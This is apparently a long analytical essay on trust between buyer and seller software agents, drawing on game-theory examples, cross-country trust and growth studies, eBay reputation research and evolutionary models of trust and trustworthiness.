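| Buyer agent's choice | Buyer | Buyer and seller together | Together, leaving out cheats' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust blindly | −2 | 11 | 5 |
| Check at a cost of 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
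| Check at a cost of 8 | −1 | 6 | 6 |

When the check costs 2, the buyer chooses it out of self-interest, and the joint surplus of 12 beats blind trust on either count. When the check costs 8, the buyer refuses again and the shortfall returns. At this share of honest sellers, the buyer's choice changes when the check costs 7, which is what the buyer expects to earn from honest sellers. Buyers can therefore seem to trust too little when they actually lack an affordable way to check sellers.

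Cheap checks do not remove the shortfall completely. If a check costs 2, it benefits the two sides together whenever *p* exceeds 0.1, but the buyer will not check when *p* is below 0.2. The loss between those values is small, for example 1 per encounter when *p* is 0.15.

A check that is too expensive for one buyer may be worth buying if several share the cost. If two buyers split the cost of 8 and both use the result, each pays 4 and expects to gain 3. But if the result becomes public, a third buyer can use it for free, so each buyer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Checking has the same problem as the first deal. *The Idea of Social Capital* (Rasmusen, 2002) gives a close parallel. When a volunteer neighbourhood patrol stops a stranger from being mugged, most of the benefit goes to the stranger, not the person on patrol.

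Checks also help buyers who never see the results, because they deter cheats. Suppose sellers can choose whether to deliver, and some buyers check sellers while the rest trust blindly. An honest seller earns 10 from every buyer, while a cheat earns 20 from each buyer who doesn't check and nothing from the others. Cheating is therefore more profitable than honesty only if fewer than half the buyers check. Once more than half check, the rest are safe too, without paying for any checks.

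This safety does not last if buyers act only in their own interest. When no seller cheats, checks find nothing, so a buyer saves 2 by skipping one. As more buyers skip checks, cheating becomes profitable again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It is in balance when half the buyers check and one seller in 15 cheats, because the average loss from blind trust then equals the cost of a check. Buyers then earn about 7.3 per encounter. If slightly more than half of them could commit to checking every time, no seller would gain by cheating and buyers would average about 9. Free-riding on one another's checks therefore reduces buyers' earnings by roughly 1.7 per encounter.

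Agents may therefore check too little, just as they may trust too little. Urging them to trust more could make the first problem worse, since a buyer that switches from checking to blind trust gives up both the information and the deterrent that checks provide. Agents can also check too much when bad deals come from carelessness and the seller's saving should count. At an honest share of 0.9, a buyer will pay 2 for a check because it raises the buyer's own expected gain from 6 to 7, even though it lowers the joint total from 17 to 16. Against deliberate cheats, though, too little checking is the more serious worry.

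### Is trust in short supply, or trustworthiness?

The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), objected to treating trust as a good in itself, because trusting people helps when they deserve it but does harm when they do not. In his view, trustworthiness is what benefits everyone. If people were more trustworthy, they would have good reason to trust each other and would not need encouragement.

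The running example supports him. If the honest share rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the buyer's expected result from blind trust goes from −2 to 2, so it starts dealing without being pushed, and the joint total rises from 11 to 14. Pushing the buyer to trust at 0.7 gets the pair the 11, but the buyer's principal loses an average of 2 per deal. In Dupont and Karpoff's model, too, the buyer's trust only gives the seller an opportunity, and the effect on the community depends on whether the seller delivers.

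The best reply is that trustworthiness produces nothing until someone acts on it. At 0.7, seven in ten sellers would deliver, but none gets an order. Coleman (1988), in *The Creation and Destruction of Social Capital*, credited the achievements of successful groups to both trust and trustworthiness.

*A Matter of Trust* (Dasgupta, 2011) gives an example in which a lack of trust is the only obstacle to a profitable deal. A trader has materials worth $4,000 and can sell finished goods. A maker can turn the materials into goods worth $8,000 but has no access to the market, and could otherwise do $2,000 worth of work at home. They agree that the trader will keep $5,000 and the maker $3,000, which would leave each $1,000 better off than working apart. But the maker fears that the trader will keep all $8,000.

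The same opportunity comes up every year, and the maker would never work for the trader again after a betrayal. By cheating, the trader would gain an extra $4,000 once but give up $1,000 that year and in each later year. If the yearly risk that the business will end for some other reason is below one-third, honesty pays and the partnership can work. But it is equally consistent for each to expect the worst of the other. The maker then stays at home, the trader sends no materials, and neither ever learns that they could have worked together. Dasgupta writes that he has known this result for years and still finds it disturbing.

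Hardin could accept most of this, because the trader and the maker lack accurate beliefs, and nobody is asking them to be more generous than the evidence warrants. Dasgupta defines trust as having correct expectations about other people's promises, so paying a probable cheat would not count as trust. But where checks are expensive, accurate beliefs about strangers come from buyers that take a chance on them, usually at some cost to themselves. More trustworthy sellers would lower that cost without removing it, so this part of the externality claim holds despite Hardin's objection.

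### When agents trust strangers too little

The claim holds when a trial would benefit people as a group but not the buyer that makes it, and when a reliable check costs that buyer more than it expects to earn. In the standing example, this means an honest share between 0.6 and 0.75 and a check that costs more than about 7. The lower limit drops if later buyers will learn how the deal went. Three other things have to be true as well:

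- The stranger's sale is not simply taken from an equally good supplier.
- Honest sellers cannot win over the first buyer with a discount or a free sample.
- A cheat that gets paid does not bring in more than about one other.

Very small purchases meet these conditions only in part. The agent that pays 5 cents for data worth 15 cents breaks even when one seller in three is honest. If supplying the data costs the seller almost nothing, counting honest sellers' gains as well, but not cheats', lowers the threshold to one in four. The two thresholds are so close that buyers will seldom be too cautious, and the mistake would cost pennies. The exception is a seller with thousands of possible customers, because a public record of reliable delivery could be worth far more to it than the first payment.

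A buyer making a very large purchase should check for its own protection, and the danger is that it will rely on someone else's check instead.

The claim is most plausible for purchases in between, especially of specialised work that is hard to judge in advance. Suppose an unknown agent offers to translate a shop's product pages into Finnish. A proper review by a human translator might cost more than the shop would gain from the job, so the shop's agent declines, and the next shop's agent declines for the same reason. A developer or platform whose agents serve both shops would also count what the second shop could learn from the first shop's trial, and might find the trial worth paying for.

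## What have human economies and marketplaces shown about trust in strangers?

The standing example shows when one buyer's caution could harm other people more than it helps the buyer, but not how often this happens. Human economies give some evidence. Economists have looked for two effects that should appear if trust in strangers benefits people outside the deal. Countries with more trust should do better than similar countries with less, and a bad purchase in a marketplace should hurt sellers who had nothing to do with it.

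### Trust and growth across countries

People in richer countries tend to be more trusting. *Trust and social capital* (Algan, 2018) compares 106 countries by average income and by the share of people who said in surveys that most people can be trusted. That share ranges from 68 per cent in Norway to 4 per cent in Trinidad and Tobago. Differences in trust statistically account for about a fifth of the differences in income.

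Growth is a better test of trust's economic effects than income, because a country may have become rich long before anyone measured its trust. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, found that trust and civic norms were associated with better economic performance in 29 market economies. Membership of clubs and associations, which Putnam had treated as a sign of social capital in Italy, was not. The link between trust and growth was somewhat fragile, since it depended partly on South Korea and Brazil and lost statistical significance once the calculation controlled for investment.

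In *Trust and Growth*, Zak and Knack (2001) extended the sample to 41 countries, including more poor ones, and found a more robust link between trust and growth. They compared growth between 1970 and 1992, adjusting for starting income, schooling and the price of investment goods. Income per head grew nearly one percentage point a year faster where the share of people giving the trusting answer was 15 percentage points higher. Over 22 years, that would make a country more than a fifth richer than it would otherwise have been. Investment as a share of national income was also nearly one percentage point higher for every 7 percentage points of additional trust.

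Their explanation resembles the buyer agent's problem. In their model, people can save only through brokers, whom they meet at random and deal with once. Only the broker knows what an investment really earned, so the broker can cheat. A saver can limit the cheating by investigating, but that takes time away from work. People in a low-trust country therefore produce less, and save less because they expect to lose part of the return. If trust is low enough, saving cannot sustain growth and the country stays poor. The data fit this reasonably well, since poorer countries tended to catch up with richer ones only where more than about a quarter of people gave the trusting answer.

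None of this proves that trust caused the growth. About half of the trust figures came from surveys in the middle of the period and the rest from later ones, so growth may have made people more trusting. Zak and Knack reply that trust changes slowly. Countries' scores in 1981 and in 1990–91 had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also repeated the calculation using only the part of trust that a country's religious make-up predicts, since growth in the 1970s did not determine how many Catholics or Muslims lived there, and the estimate hardly changed. But this method works only if religion affects growth solely through trust, and religion could easily also affect growth through law or politics.

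The effect of courts is harder to separate from that of trust. Courts that enforce contracts raise income directly and also make strangers safer to deal with, so they could produce the whole correlation between trust and income even if trust had no effect. Trust was higher where contracts were reliable and corruption was rare. Zak and Knack accept that they could not establish whether trust or good laws came first, because trusting societies may also find it easier to agree on good laws.

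### Trust that immigrants took with them

Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to rule out every permanent feature of a country, such as its geography or legal tradition, by studying changes over time. Nobody ran trust surveys in 1935, so they used the American descendants of immigrants instead. Parents pass on some of their trust to their children, and a family that left Italy in 1900 presumably took with it some of the trust that Italians had then. The method had three steps:

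1. They took Americans' answers to the trust question, grouped them by 24 countries or regions of origin, and adjusted for age, education, income and other differences.
2. They divided each group by when the family probably arrived, to estimate the trust that people in the old country had inherited by 1935 and by 2000. A child of immigrants counted towards the 1935 figure if born before 1910, and towards the 2000 figure if born between 1910 and 1975.
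3. They compared the change in inherited trust with the change in the old country's income, both relative to Sweden.

The two changes were closely correlated. With Sweden's level of inherited trust, income per head in 2000 would have been an estimated 6 per cent higher in the United Kingdom, 17 per cent higher in Italy, 69 per cent higher in Russia and 546 per cent higher in Africa. The figure for Africa is hard to take literally because the data treat Africa as one country, and because most Americans of African origin in these surveys descend from people whom slave traders brought by force. Their answers therefore also reflect what happened to their families in America.

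The other figures have problems too. If the descendants' answers capture trust in the old country, they should resemble survey answers given there. The resemblance was modest for 2000 and absent for 1935. Algan and Cahuc concluded that trust in those countries had changed over the century, but there would also be no resemblance if the 1935 figures were mostly noise. Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, point out that most of the 1935 estimates rest on "tiny samples", although they do not dispute the link with growth.

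*A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"* (Eder, 2018) disputes the original study's conclusions. The original study used different time lags for inherited trust and initial income, which may have biased the result. Some of its robustness checks could have removed that bias, but they had data problems and left out a constant term. When Eder corrected these errors, the results no longer supported the main findings. Algan still describes the relationship between trust and growth as "likely to be causal", which seems too confident given this replication.

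Even a sound estimate would not settle whether trust has an externality. A country of trusting people might be rich only because trusting raises each person's own income, as the income survey by Butler and colleagues suggests it would for many. The gains would then all be private, and nobody would have a reason to trust more than benefits them personally. To find an externality, researchers need to hold a person's own trust constant and vary other people's. Algan reports that Boarini and colleagues did something like this for life satisfaction and found that people were more satisfied in countries with higher average trust, whatever their own level of trust. An externality would produce this pattern, but honest officials and safe streets would also make people both more satisfied and more trusting.

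### What the survey question measures

All of these studies rely on the standard survey question about trusting most people. People who answer that you "can't be too careful" may think strangers are dishonest, or may just dislike risk. The question also doesn't specify why a stranger might behave well. Zak and Knack chose it partly because it includes trust that comes from effective laws. It therefore mixes what Yamagishi calls trust and assurance, and a Norwegian who trusts strangers may be relying on Norwegian courts.

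The best-known check on trust scores used wallets that researchers had pretended to lose. In countries with higher scores, people who found one returned it with its contents more often. This shows that the scores reflect real behavior, but returning a wallet is a sign of trustworthiness rather than trust.

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues tested that distinction in *Measuring Trust* (2000) by surveying Harvard students and later having them play trust games for money. The standard question predicted how trustworthy a student would be much better than how trusting. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending possessions or leaving a door unlocked, predicted trust better. If this holds generally, a country's trust score mostly measures how many honest people live there, and the growth studies support Hardin's argument that trustworthiness is what benefits everyone.

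Later experiments gave conflicting results. Algan lists several in which answers to the question predicted trusting behaviour, trustworthy behaviour or different things in different countries. The most representative evidence comes from TrustLab, a project of the OECD and the Paris university Sciences Po, in which about 1,000 people in each country answer survey questions and play games for real money. In its first results, people who gave more trusting answers also trusted more in the game, and their answers reflected both altruism and how trustworthy they expected others to be. Expected trustworthiness is closer to the meaning of *p*, and the samples are much more representative than a group of Harvard students. But whether the answers measure trust or trustworthiness, they don't support making agents more trusting while the share of honest agents stays the same. In a high-trust country,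 people expect more of strangers and strangers are also more trustworthy, and the growth studies cannot separate the two.

### What people do with real money

Trust games measure trust and trustworthiness separately. *Trust Games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 versions of the investment game with more than 23,000 participants. On average, first players sent about half of their money, and second players returned about 37 per cent of what they could have.

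When the money sent is tripled, as is usual, the first player breaks even if a third of the tripled sum comes back. Someone who sends $5 creates $15, gets back about $5.55 at the average rate and leaves the other player with $9.45. The sender gains 55 cents by trusting, and the stranger gains more than seventeen times as much. The stranger's share is an unusually clear example of the seller's gain in the previous calculations, and a sender who cared only about money would have little reason to create it. But the game makes trust look better than it should, because cheating only transfers money between the players and doesn't destroy any.

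Simpler games, in which players either trust or don't, are easier to compare with the standing example. Zak and Knack summarise early experiments in which half of the first movers trusted an anonymous partner and three-quarters of second movers chose not to cheat. Three-quarters is also the break-even share in the standing example, so a buyer agent that met strangers as honest as these players, at the example's stakes, would gain nothing on average by trusting them blindly.

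Most participants in such experiments have been students, usually in Western countries, and the sums are small. Johnson and Mislin also found that people sent less in African studies than in North American ones, so a single human average hides regional differences. The results still have some relevance outside the laboratory. In a microcredit programme in Peru, Karlan found that borrowers' behaviour in a trust game helped predict whether they repaid their loans up to a year later.

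Players in a standard trust game also can't choose whom they meet, whereas people in a market can drop a partner who cheats them. In the market experiment reported in *Market as a process for the discovery of whom not to trust*, subjects gave strangers the benefit of the doubt. Trusting strangers at first and then avoiding those who cheat is sensible when the first loss is small and cheats remain recognisable. If either condition fails, the buyer keeps losing money to cheats.

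### What a bad seller costs other sellers

The most direct evidence of a spillover comes from eBay. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used the company's internal data to study what buyers did after a good or bad purchase. They first needed a better measure of seller quality, because public ratings barely distinguished one seller from another. The average seller had more than 99 per cent positive feedback, largely because many unhappy buyers left none.

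Nosko and Tadelis divided each eBay seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including those that nobody rated, which lowered the average score to about 64 per cent. Buyers could not see this score, but those who had bought from a low-scoring seller were less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again. They seem to have judged the whole site by one seller, so honest sellers lost customers because of someone else's conduct.

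This pattern alone could mislead, because bargain hunters might both choose worse sellers and be less loyal to eBay. To test this, the company changed its search ranking for a randomly chosen group of users so that sellers with better hidden scores appeared higher. These users were more likely to come back and buy again than those who saw the normal ranking. Because chance decided who saw which ranking, differences between the buyers cannot explain this result.

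This externality can count against trusting strangers. In the standing example, self-interested buyers trust strangers too much if each paid cheat does more than 30 of harm to other people. If the honest share is 0.75 and a buyer leaves the market after a bad deal, giving up four purchases, three of those would have gone to honest sellers, who lose 30 in total. If buyers give up more than four purchases per bad deal, the harm therefore exceeds 30 and they are trusting strangers too much.

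The calculation leaves out two effects. Some of those purchases will move to honest sellers elsewhere, which reduces the loss to society. Good deals also encourage buyers to return, so a reliable stranger benefits other sellers too. Nosko and Tadelis's experiment measured the benefit of sending buyers to better sellers, not what would have happened if buyers had trusted more. eBay made buyers more likely to meet honest sellers, rather than asking buyers to be less suspicious. It had a reason to, since it earns fees when buyers return.

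### How much of this applies to software agents

The people in these studies had names, consciences and limited time. Agent markets change all three, and some of these changes favor more trust in strangers while others favor less.

The human evidence is too optimistic for markets where agents can easily create new identities. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) found that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to a dealer's established identity than to new ones he ran himself, so he had something to lose by cheating under his own name. A seller agent that can open a new wallet in seconds may have nothing to lose under its current one. If it cheats and switches wallets, buyers can't recognise it, so they have to trust every newcomer less. The spillover that Nosko and Tadelis found is therefore likely to be larger in an open market than on eBay.

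When many sellers behave identically, large blind commitments become more dangerous but small trials become more useful. Johnson and Mislin's participants each made their own decision, whereas thousands of seller agents may run the same model with the same instructions. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that every seller of a certain kind delivers and a 20 per cent chance that every one cheats. A single blind deal is worth 2 on average, the same as in a mixed population with an honest share of 0.8. If the buyer commits to 100 deals at once, it has a one-in-five chance of losing 3,000. If it tries one seller first and makes the other 99 deals only if that seller delivers, it risks 30 and expects to gain 794.

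This works only if the buyer can tell which sellers run the same model, and a dishonest agent has reason to pose as a copy of an honest one. What the buyer learns can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight. National trust scores, by comparison, barely changed in a decade.

Zak and Knack treat legal punishment, guilt and ostracism as separate restraints on a dishonest broker. A seller agent can't go to prison, and guilt can't be relied on to stop it, though the law can still punish its principal if someone can identify it. Good training might make an agent deliver more reliably than conscience makes people deliver. But a fraudster who employs people has to find some who are willing to cheat and keep quiet about it, while one who runs agents may need only a suitable model and an instruction. The share of people who act honestly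 in laboratory games is therefore a poor starting estimate for agents, and it could be too high or too low.

Fast checking weakens one of the main arguments for trust. In the broker model, trusting societies produce more because people spend less time investigating each other. An agent that can investigate in a second for almost nothing saves very little by trusting. In the standing example, when 98% of sellers are honest, a check that costs 2 is not worth buying. If the check costs 0.1, the buyer earns 9.7 by checking and 9.2 by trusting blindly, so it should keep checking even though nearly all sellers are honest. Some checks are this cheap, such as confirming a signature or running tests on code. But finding out whether a photograph is stolen or a Finnish translation reads well can still cost more than the purchase, and the human evidence applies best to that kind of work.

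Complete logs could fix the problem that inflated eBay's ratings. An agent can record every request, payment and delivery, and can report on each deal without getting bored or wanting to avoid an argument with the seller. But a log can show that a file arrived without showing whether it was any good. Every x402 payment on Base leaves a permanent public record, yet Ling and colleagues could trace only a tiny part of the money to a service they could identify. A firm may also keep its agents' reports private because sharing them would help its competitors. Logs will be most useful to a platform or developer that can compare many agents' results and, like eBay, makes money when buyers return.

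## Can trust in strangers last when successful behaviour is copied?

A platform or developer that can compare many agents' results will run more copies of the agents that make money and retire the rest, and its competitors will do the same. The honest share *p*, which was an assumed value in the calculations so far, then depends on which sellers recently earned the most, and buyers' willingness to trust depends on which buyers earned the most. Evolutionary game theory studies how such populations change. Biologists developed much of it to explain animal behaviour, but the same mathematics describes imitation.

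### How copying works

The standard model, called replicator dynamics, describes a large population in which each member follows one fixed strategy. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average and declines when it earns less. If *H* is what an honest seller earns on average and *C* is what a cheat earns, then

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *C*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) makes change slow when nearly all sellers behave alike, because sellers change only by copying someone who behaves differently. A strategy that nobody uses cannot spread, however profitable it would be.

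Successful behaviour can spread among AI agents without any agent intending to copy it. A developer tests five prompts and deploys the one that earned most. A shop switches to a purchasing agent that lost less money last quarter, and small sellers clone a configuration that someone posted with its sales figures. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well in training, does something similar inside a single model. *Learning to trust strangers* (Courtois and Tazdaït, 2011) cites earlier work showing that imitation and several learning rules from psychology lead to this equation or something close to it, so the exact form of copying may not matter much.

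Buyers copy other buyers and sellers copy other sellers, so each side needs its own equation.

### Without information, honesty declines first

Suppose buyers in the standing example cannot check or recognise sellers. If a share *x* of buyers trust strangers, an honest seller earns 10*x* per encounter and a cheat earns 20*x*. Cheating pays more as long as any buyers trust strangers, so honesty declines. Trust spreads among buyers while *p* is above the break-even share of 0.75 and declines when *p* is below it.

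Suppose 90 per cent of sellers are honest at first and half the buyers trust them. The share of buyers who trust sellers rises to about 65 per cent because most deals are still good. Meanwhile, sellers are switching to cheating. When the honest share drops below 75 per cent, trusting buyers start to lose money, and their number falls towards zero.

Solving the two equations together shows that about 39 per cent of sellers are still honest at the end. They survive only because trade has stopped. Honest sellers and cheats both earn nothing without customers, so no seller has a reason to switch. Buyers stay away because 39 per cent is far below the threshold at which they would gain by trying a seller at random.

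### When some buyers know the record

Now let a share *q* of buyers know each seller's record and deal only with honest sellers. Among the remaining buyers, a share *x* trust blindly and the others refuse. An honest seller can sell to the informed buyers and the blind trusters, while a cheat can sell only to the blind trusters but earns twice as much from each.

- An honest seller earns 10[*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*].
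- A cheat earns 20(1 − *q*)*x*.

Honesty therefore pays only while *q* exceeds (1 − *q*)*x*, or in other words while informed buyers outnumber blind trusters.

If *q* is 0.2, honest and cheating sellers earn the same when a quarter of the uninformed buyers trust (*x* = 0.25). Blind trust still breaks even when three-quarters of sellers are honest, so the market is at rest when both conditions hold. If it starts anywhere else, it circles this point without ever settling. When most sellers are honest, more buyers trust, which makes cheating profitable. Honesty then falls, buyers withdraw, and the remaining business comes mostly from informed buyers, so honesty becomes more profitable again. If half the uninformed buyers trust and 75 per cent of sellers are honest at the start, the trusting share swings between 8 and 50 per cent and the honest share between 64 and 84 per cent. Averaged over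 a full cycle, both shares equal their values at the rest point.

| Informed buyers *q* | Uninformed buyers who trust, on average | Honest sellers, on average | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 75% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 75% | 8 |
| above 0.5 | 100% in the end | 100% in the end | 10 in the end |

Up to *q* = 0.5, better information increases trust and trade but does not make sellers more honest on average, because when average honesty rises above 75 per cent, more buyers trust blindly. Once more than half the buyers are informed, honest sellers do better than dishonest ones even if all the other buyers trust blindly.

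If an honest seller earns *h* from a deal and a cheat earns *k*, the share of buyers who must be informed for honesty to earn as much as cheating is 1 − *h*/*k*. For example, if an honest seller earns 10, half of buyers must be informed when a cheat earns 20, but only one in six when a cheat earns 12.

### Why encouraging blind trust backfires

Suppose a platform tries to increase trade by paying uninformed buyers 4 each time they trust a stranger. Blind trust now breaks even when 65 per cent of sellers are honest, so the long-run average honest share falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Average trust does not change, because it depends on the point at which sellers earn the same from honesty and cheating, and the payment does not affect sellers' earnings.

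A fixed default can do more harm. Suppose a developer's agents always trust strangers and make up 30 per cent of the uninformed buyers. Out of every 100 buyers, at least 24 then trust blindly and only 20 are informed, so cheating always pays more than honesty. Honest sellers disappear, the other uninformed buyers stop trusting, and the informed buyers have nobody to buy from. The developer's agents lose 30 on every deal until the developer withdraws them.

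The earlier argument that trying a stranger benefits later buyers depends on those buyers learning the result, and the blind trusters here tell nobody how their deals went. Their trials only give cheats another customer, whereas publishing the results would help turn uninformed buyers into informed ones and so raise *q*. A developer or platform that wants to help the market should therefore put more effort into getting its agents to report on strangers than to trust them.

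### Why published models disagree

Some evolutionary models predict that trust in strangers will spread, and others predict that it will disappear. Most of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about sellers.

Courtois and Tazdaït's result is among the most hopeful. Buyers who copy successful behaviour all end up trusting strangers if the share of good suppliers exceeds the threshold for blind trust. But they hold that share fixed and leave the evolution of trustworthiness to later research. Their result therefore shows that buyers can learn the right response to a given population by copying, but it doesn't show that suppliers will stay honest while buyers learn.

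They also add players who both buy and sell, and assume that anyone who trusts as a buyer also delivers as a seller. If there are enough good suppliers, even the selfish players in this group become honest, because trusting is profitable and they can't trust without also delivering. With the standing example's payoffs, though, the required share of good suppliers is 100 per cent, so this never happens. The assumption is also weak for software, since a developer can easily build an agent that trusts when buying and cheats when selling.

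Trust fails in these models when sellers can change and nobody can recognise anyone. Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, simulated 500 players who each took both roles and tended to copy players with higher earnings. When any player could meet any other, trust never evolved, whatever the stakes. It typically disappeared after about 40 rounds of copying. By then, about 85 per cent of players would neither trust nor repay trust. The other 15 per cent would have repaid it, but nobody trusted them, like the idle honest sellers in the standing example. Lim and Masuda (2024), in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, extended the game to groups of investors and trustees, with players again taking both roles. Trust still failed when any player could meet any other, whether combining the investors' contributions made them worth more or less.

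Kumar and colleagues also placed players on networks, where each dealt only with its neighbours. This made little difference on grids and random networks, although it often helps cooperation in other games by letting cooperators cluster together. Trust survived only on networks where a few players had very many partners, and only when players compared total earnings without adjusting for the number of partners. Even then, the sums at risk had to be small, and in some cases players trusted others but did not repay trust. Trust probably survived because the best-connected players received so much money from others that trusting hardly reduced their totals, and their neighbours copied their behaviour. Developers could make the same mistake by copying the agent with the highest revenue without checking what it earns per deal.

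#### Known records

Giving buyers some information changes the result. *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) studies a trust game in which the investor sometimes knows in advance what share of the money the trustee will return. One of the researchers summarises the results in ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013): with enough information, everyone becomes trusting and trustworthy, but with a moderate amount, the population cycles endlessly between trust and distrust, as in the standing example. The researchers suggest that people trust strangers in anonymous experiments because humans evolved in settings where they often knew something about each other. They report that large online experiments support their theory, although the same behaviour could come from upbringing.

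*Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information* (Rauwolf and Bryson, 2018) repeated the analysis with 500 simulated investors and 500 trustees, in a game that tripled any money sent. When each investor met one trustee at a time, trust began to fail once the chance of knowing the trustee's behaviour fell below about 0.3. The formula 1 − *h*/*k* gives a threshold of one-third, because a trustee who returns just enough to satisfy an investor keeps 2 of the 3 units, while a cheat keeps all 3. This is lower than the one-half in the standing example because cheating is less tempting.

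Investors gained little from trust in this version, because trustees returned barely more than the investors had sent. Competition improved returns when investors could choose among several trustees, and returns rose with both the number of trustees and the amount of information. Trust also needed less information about each trustee, because an investor only had to know about one of them. If an investor has an 8 per cent chance of knowing about each of five trustees, the chance of knowing about at least one is one in three. Getting several quotes may therefore do more to keep sellers honest than learning a little more about a single seller. *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust* (Manapat and Rand, 2012) studied less reliable records, and Rauwolf and Bryson report that trust could still evolve with them.

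Rauwolf and Bryson also found a benefit of trusting strangers that the earlier calculations left out. They let investors evolve a minimum return they would accept from a trustee they knew about. Investors came to reject profitable but stingy offers and often held out for about half the tripled money, which pushed trustees to offer more. When the researchers removed investors' willingness to try an unknown trustee, demanding more than the minimum no longer benefited them. Buyers' willingness to try strangers can therefore keep familiar suppliers generous, which benefits every buyer. But the strategy evolved only where investors had some choice and some information, so this result does not support blind trust in a market without records.

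#### Repeated deals

Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle showed in *Trust Among Strangers* (2004) that repeated dealing can replace outside information. In their game, the first player could entrust $1 to the second. The dollar became $3, and the second player could return half or keep it all. When pairs met only once, trust died out. When the same pair played several rounds, players could use conditional strategies. A "grim" player stopped trusting for good after being cheated, while a "hopeful" one withdrew for a round and then gave the partner one more chance.

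These strategies took over once matches lasted about three rounds. A cheat facing a grim partner gets $3 once and nothing after that, while an honest player gets $1.50 every round, so the honest player has earned more by the third round. The threshold is the same in the running example, where cheating once earns 20, as much as two honest deals. When nearly everyone started out distrustful and dishonest, matches had to last about ten rounds for trust to spread.

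In long matches, about a tenth of the population trusted unconditionally, which was safe because the conditional players had driven out the cheats. Too much unconditional trust at the start, however, led most players to exploit strangers. When unconditional trusters made up 85 per cent of the starting population, about 60 per cent of players ended up using a "selfish" strategy as second movers, cheating each new partner first and behaving well only after the partner withdrew.

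Repeated dealing deters cheating more in the model than it would in many open markets. In the model, a cheat whose partner withdraws earns nothing for the rest of the match, whereas a seller agent in an open market can move on to another stranger at once. Repeated deals keep sellers honest only if new customers are hard to find or costly to take on.

#### Rewards for honest sellers

*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Lim and Masuda, 2023) kept investors and trustees in separate populations and added an institution that charges fees and pays rewards. In some earlier models, investors could copy trustees and become trustees themselves, until no investors were left. Keeping the roles separate prevented this, but trust still disappeared without rewards. Rewarding trustworthy trustees was enough to preserve trust, even without rewarding investors.

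In the running example, suppose every honest seller receives a reward of 5 and no buyer has information. An honest seller then earns 10*x* + 5 and a cheat earns 20*x*, which are equal when half the buyers trust. The market circles around that level of trust and an honest share of 75 per cent. If the reward exceeds 10, the extra gain from cheating, all sellers become honest and all buyers trust them. Rewards to investors had the opposite effect in Lim and Masuda's model, as the payment of 4 did above. Where the populations cycled, these rewards lowered the share of trustworthy trustees without increasing trust.

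A reward moves money from one party to another, so the only resources it uses up are the costs of running the scheme. In the standing example, honest trade creates 20 per deal, so a reward of 10 is worthwhile unless the institution has to collect more than 30 to pay it, because running costs would then exceed 20. Lim and Masuda found that if honest trade creates too little value compared with these costs, it is better to offer no reward and accept that there will be no trust.

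Lim and Masuda show how large a reward needs to be, but finding out who deserves it is a harder problem, and a more basic one than who would pay. The institution rewards trustworthy trustees even when nobody has dealt with them, so it must somehow know who they are. An institution that knew this could publish a list, and all buyers would then be informed. If it can reward sellers only for deliveries it has seen, a reward of 5 achieves nothing, because an honest seller earns 15*x* and a cheat still earns 20*x*. The reward would have to exceed 10 to have any effect, and sellers could try to collect it by faking deliveries to themselves.

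### Do these models fit AI agents?

The basic versions of these models assume large populations, gradual change and no foresight. Markets for AI agents may have none of these features.

Thousands of seller agents may come from a handful of developers, and chance has more influence in small populations. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, found that high trust and trustworthiness can evolve without records or rewards when there are far fewer trustees than investors. Suppose all investors trust, all trustees keep the whole tripled sum, and then one trustee starts returning half. Lim's formula, with his baseline assumption that earnings have a fairly weak influence on which strategies spread, gives this honest strategy about a 0.25 per cent chance of taking over among 50 trustees, compared with 2 per cent by pure luck. Among five trustees,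 the chance is 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by pure luck.

Honesty can therefore spread in a small group even though it earns less. But the effect depends on the number of trustees multiplied by how strongly earnings drive copying. Developers can track revenue to the cent and replace an underperforming agent in a day, so profit could easily outweigh luck even in a group of five.

Having few developers might also help because each is large enough to notice its own effect on the market. Suppose that *q* is 0.2, all sellers are honest, and uninformed buyers cannot tell which developer runs a seller. If three developers each run a third of the sellers and one switches to cheating, the honest share drops to 67 per cent. Uninformed buyers stop trusting and informed ones avoid the cheats, so the developer soon earns nothing. With five equal developers, the honest share drops only to 80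 per cent, uninformed buyers keep trusting, and the cheating developer earns 16 per encounter instead of 10. If buyers react quickly, sellers might therefore stay honest in a concentrated market but not in a slightly less concentrated one.

Simultaneous updates make the cycles worse. Imagine that every developer, once a month, switches all its agents to whatever would have earned most in the previous month. With *q* at 0.2, the market goes round in four steps:

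1. All sellers are honest, but uninformed buyers still refuse.
2. Uninformed buyers trust, and all sellers are honest.
3. Uninformed buyers still trust, but all sellers cheat.
4. Uninformed buyers refuse, and sellers, still reacting to last month's trust, go on cheating.

Over the four months, an uninformed buyer gains 10 once and loses 30 once, for an average loss of 5 per encounter. With gradual copying, these buyers break even over a cycle. In Lim and Masuda's 2023 model, the market swings between the same four extremes when investments are worth more together than separately. Buyers can protect themselves by updating faster than sellers do. If they reviewed their results every week, they would lose only in the first week of the third month.

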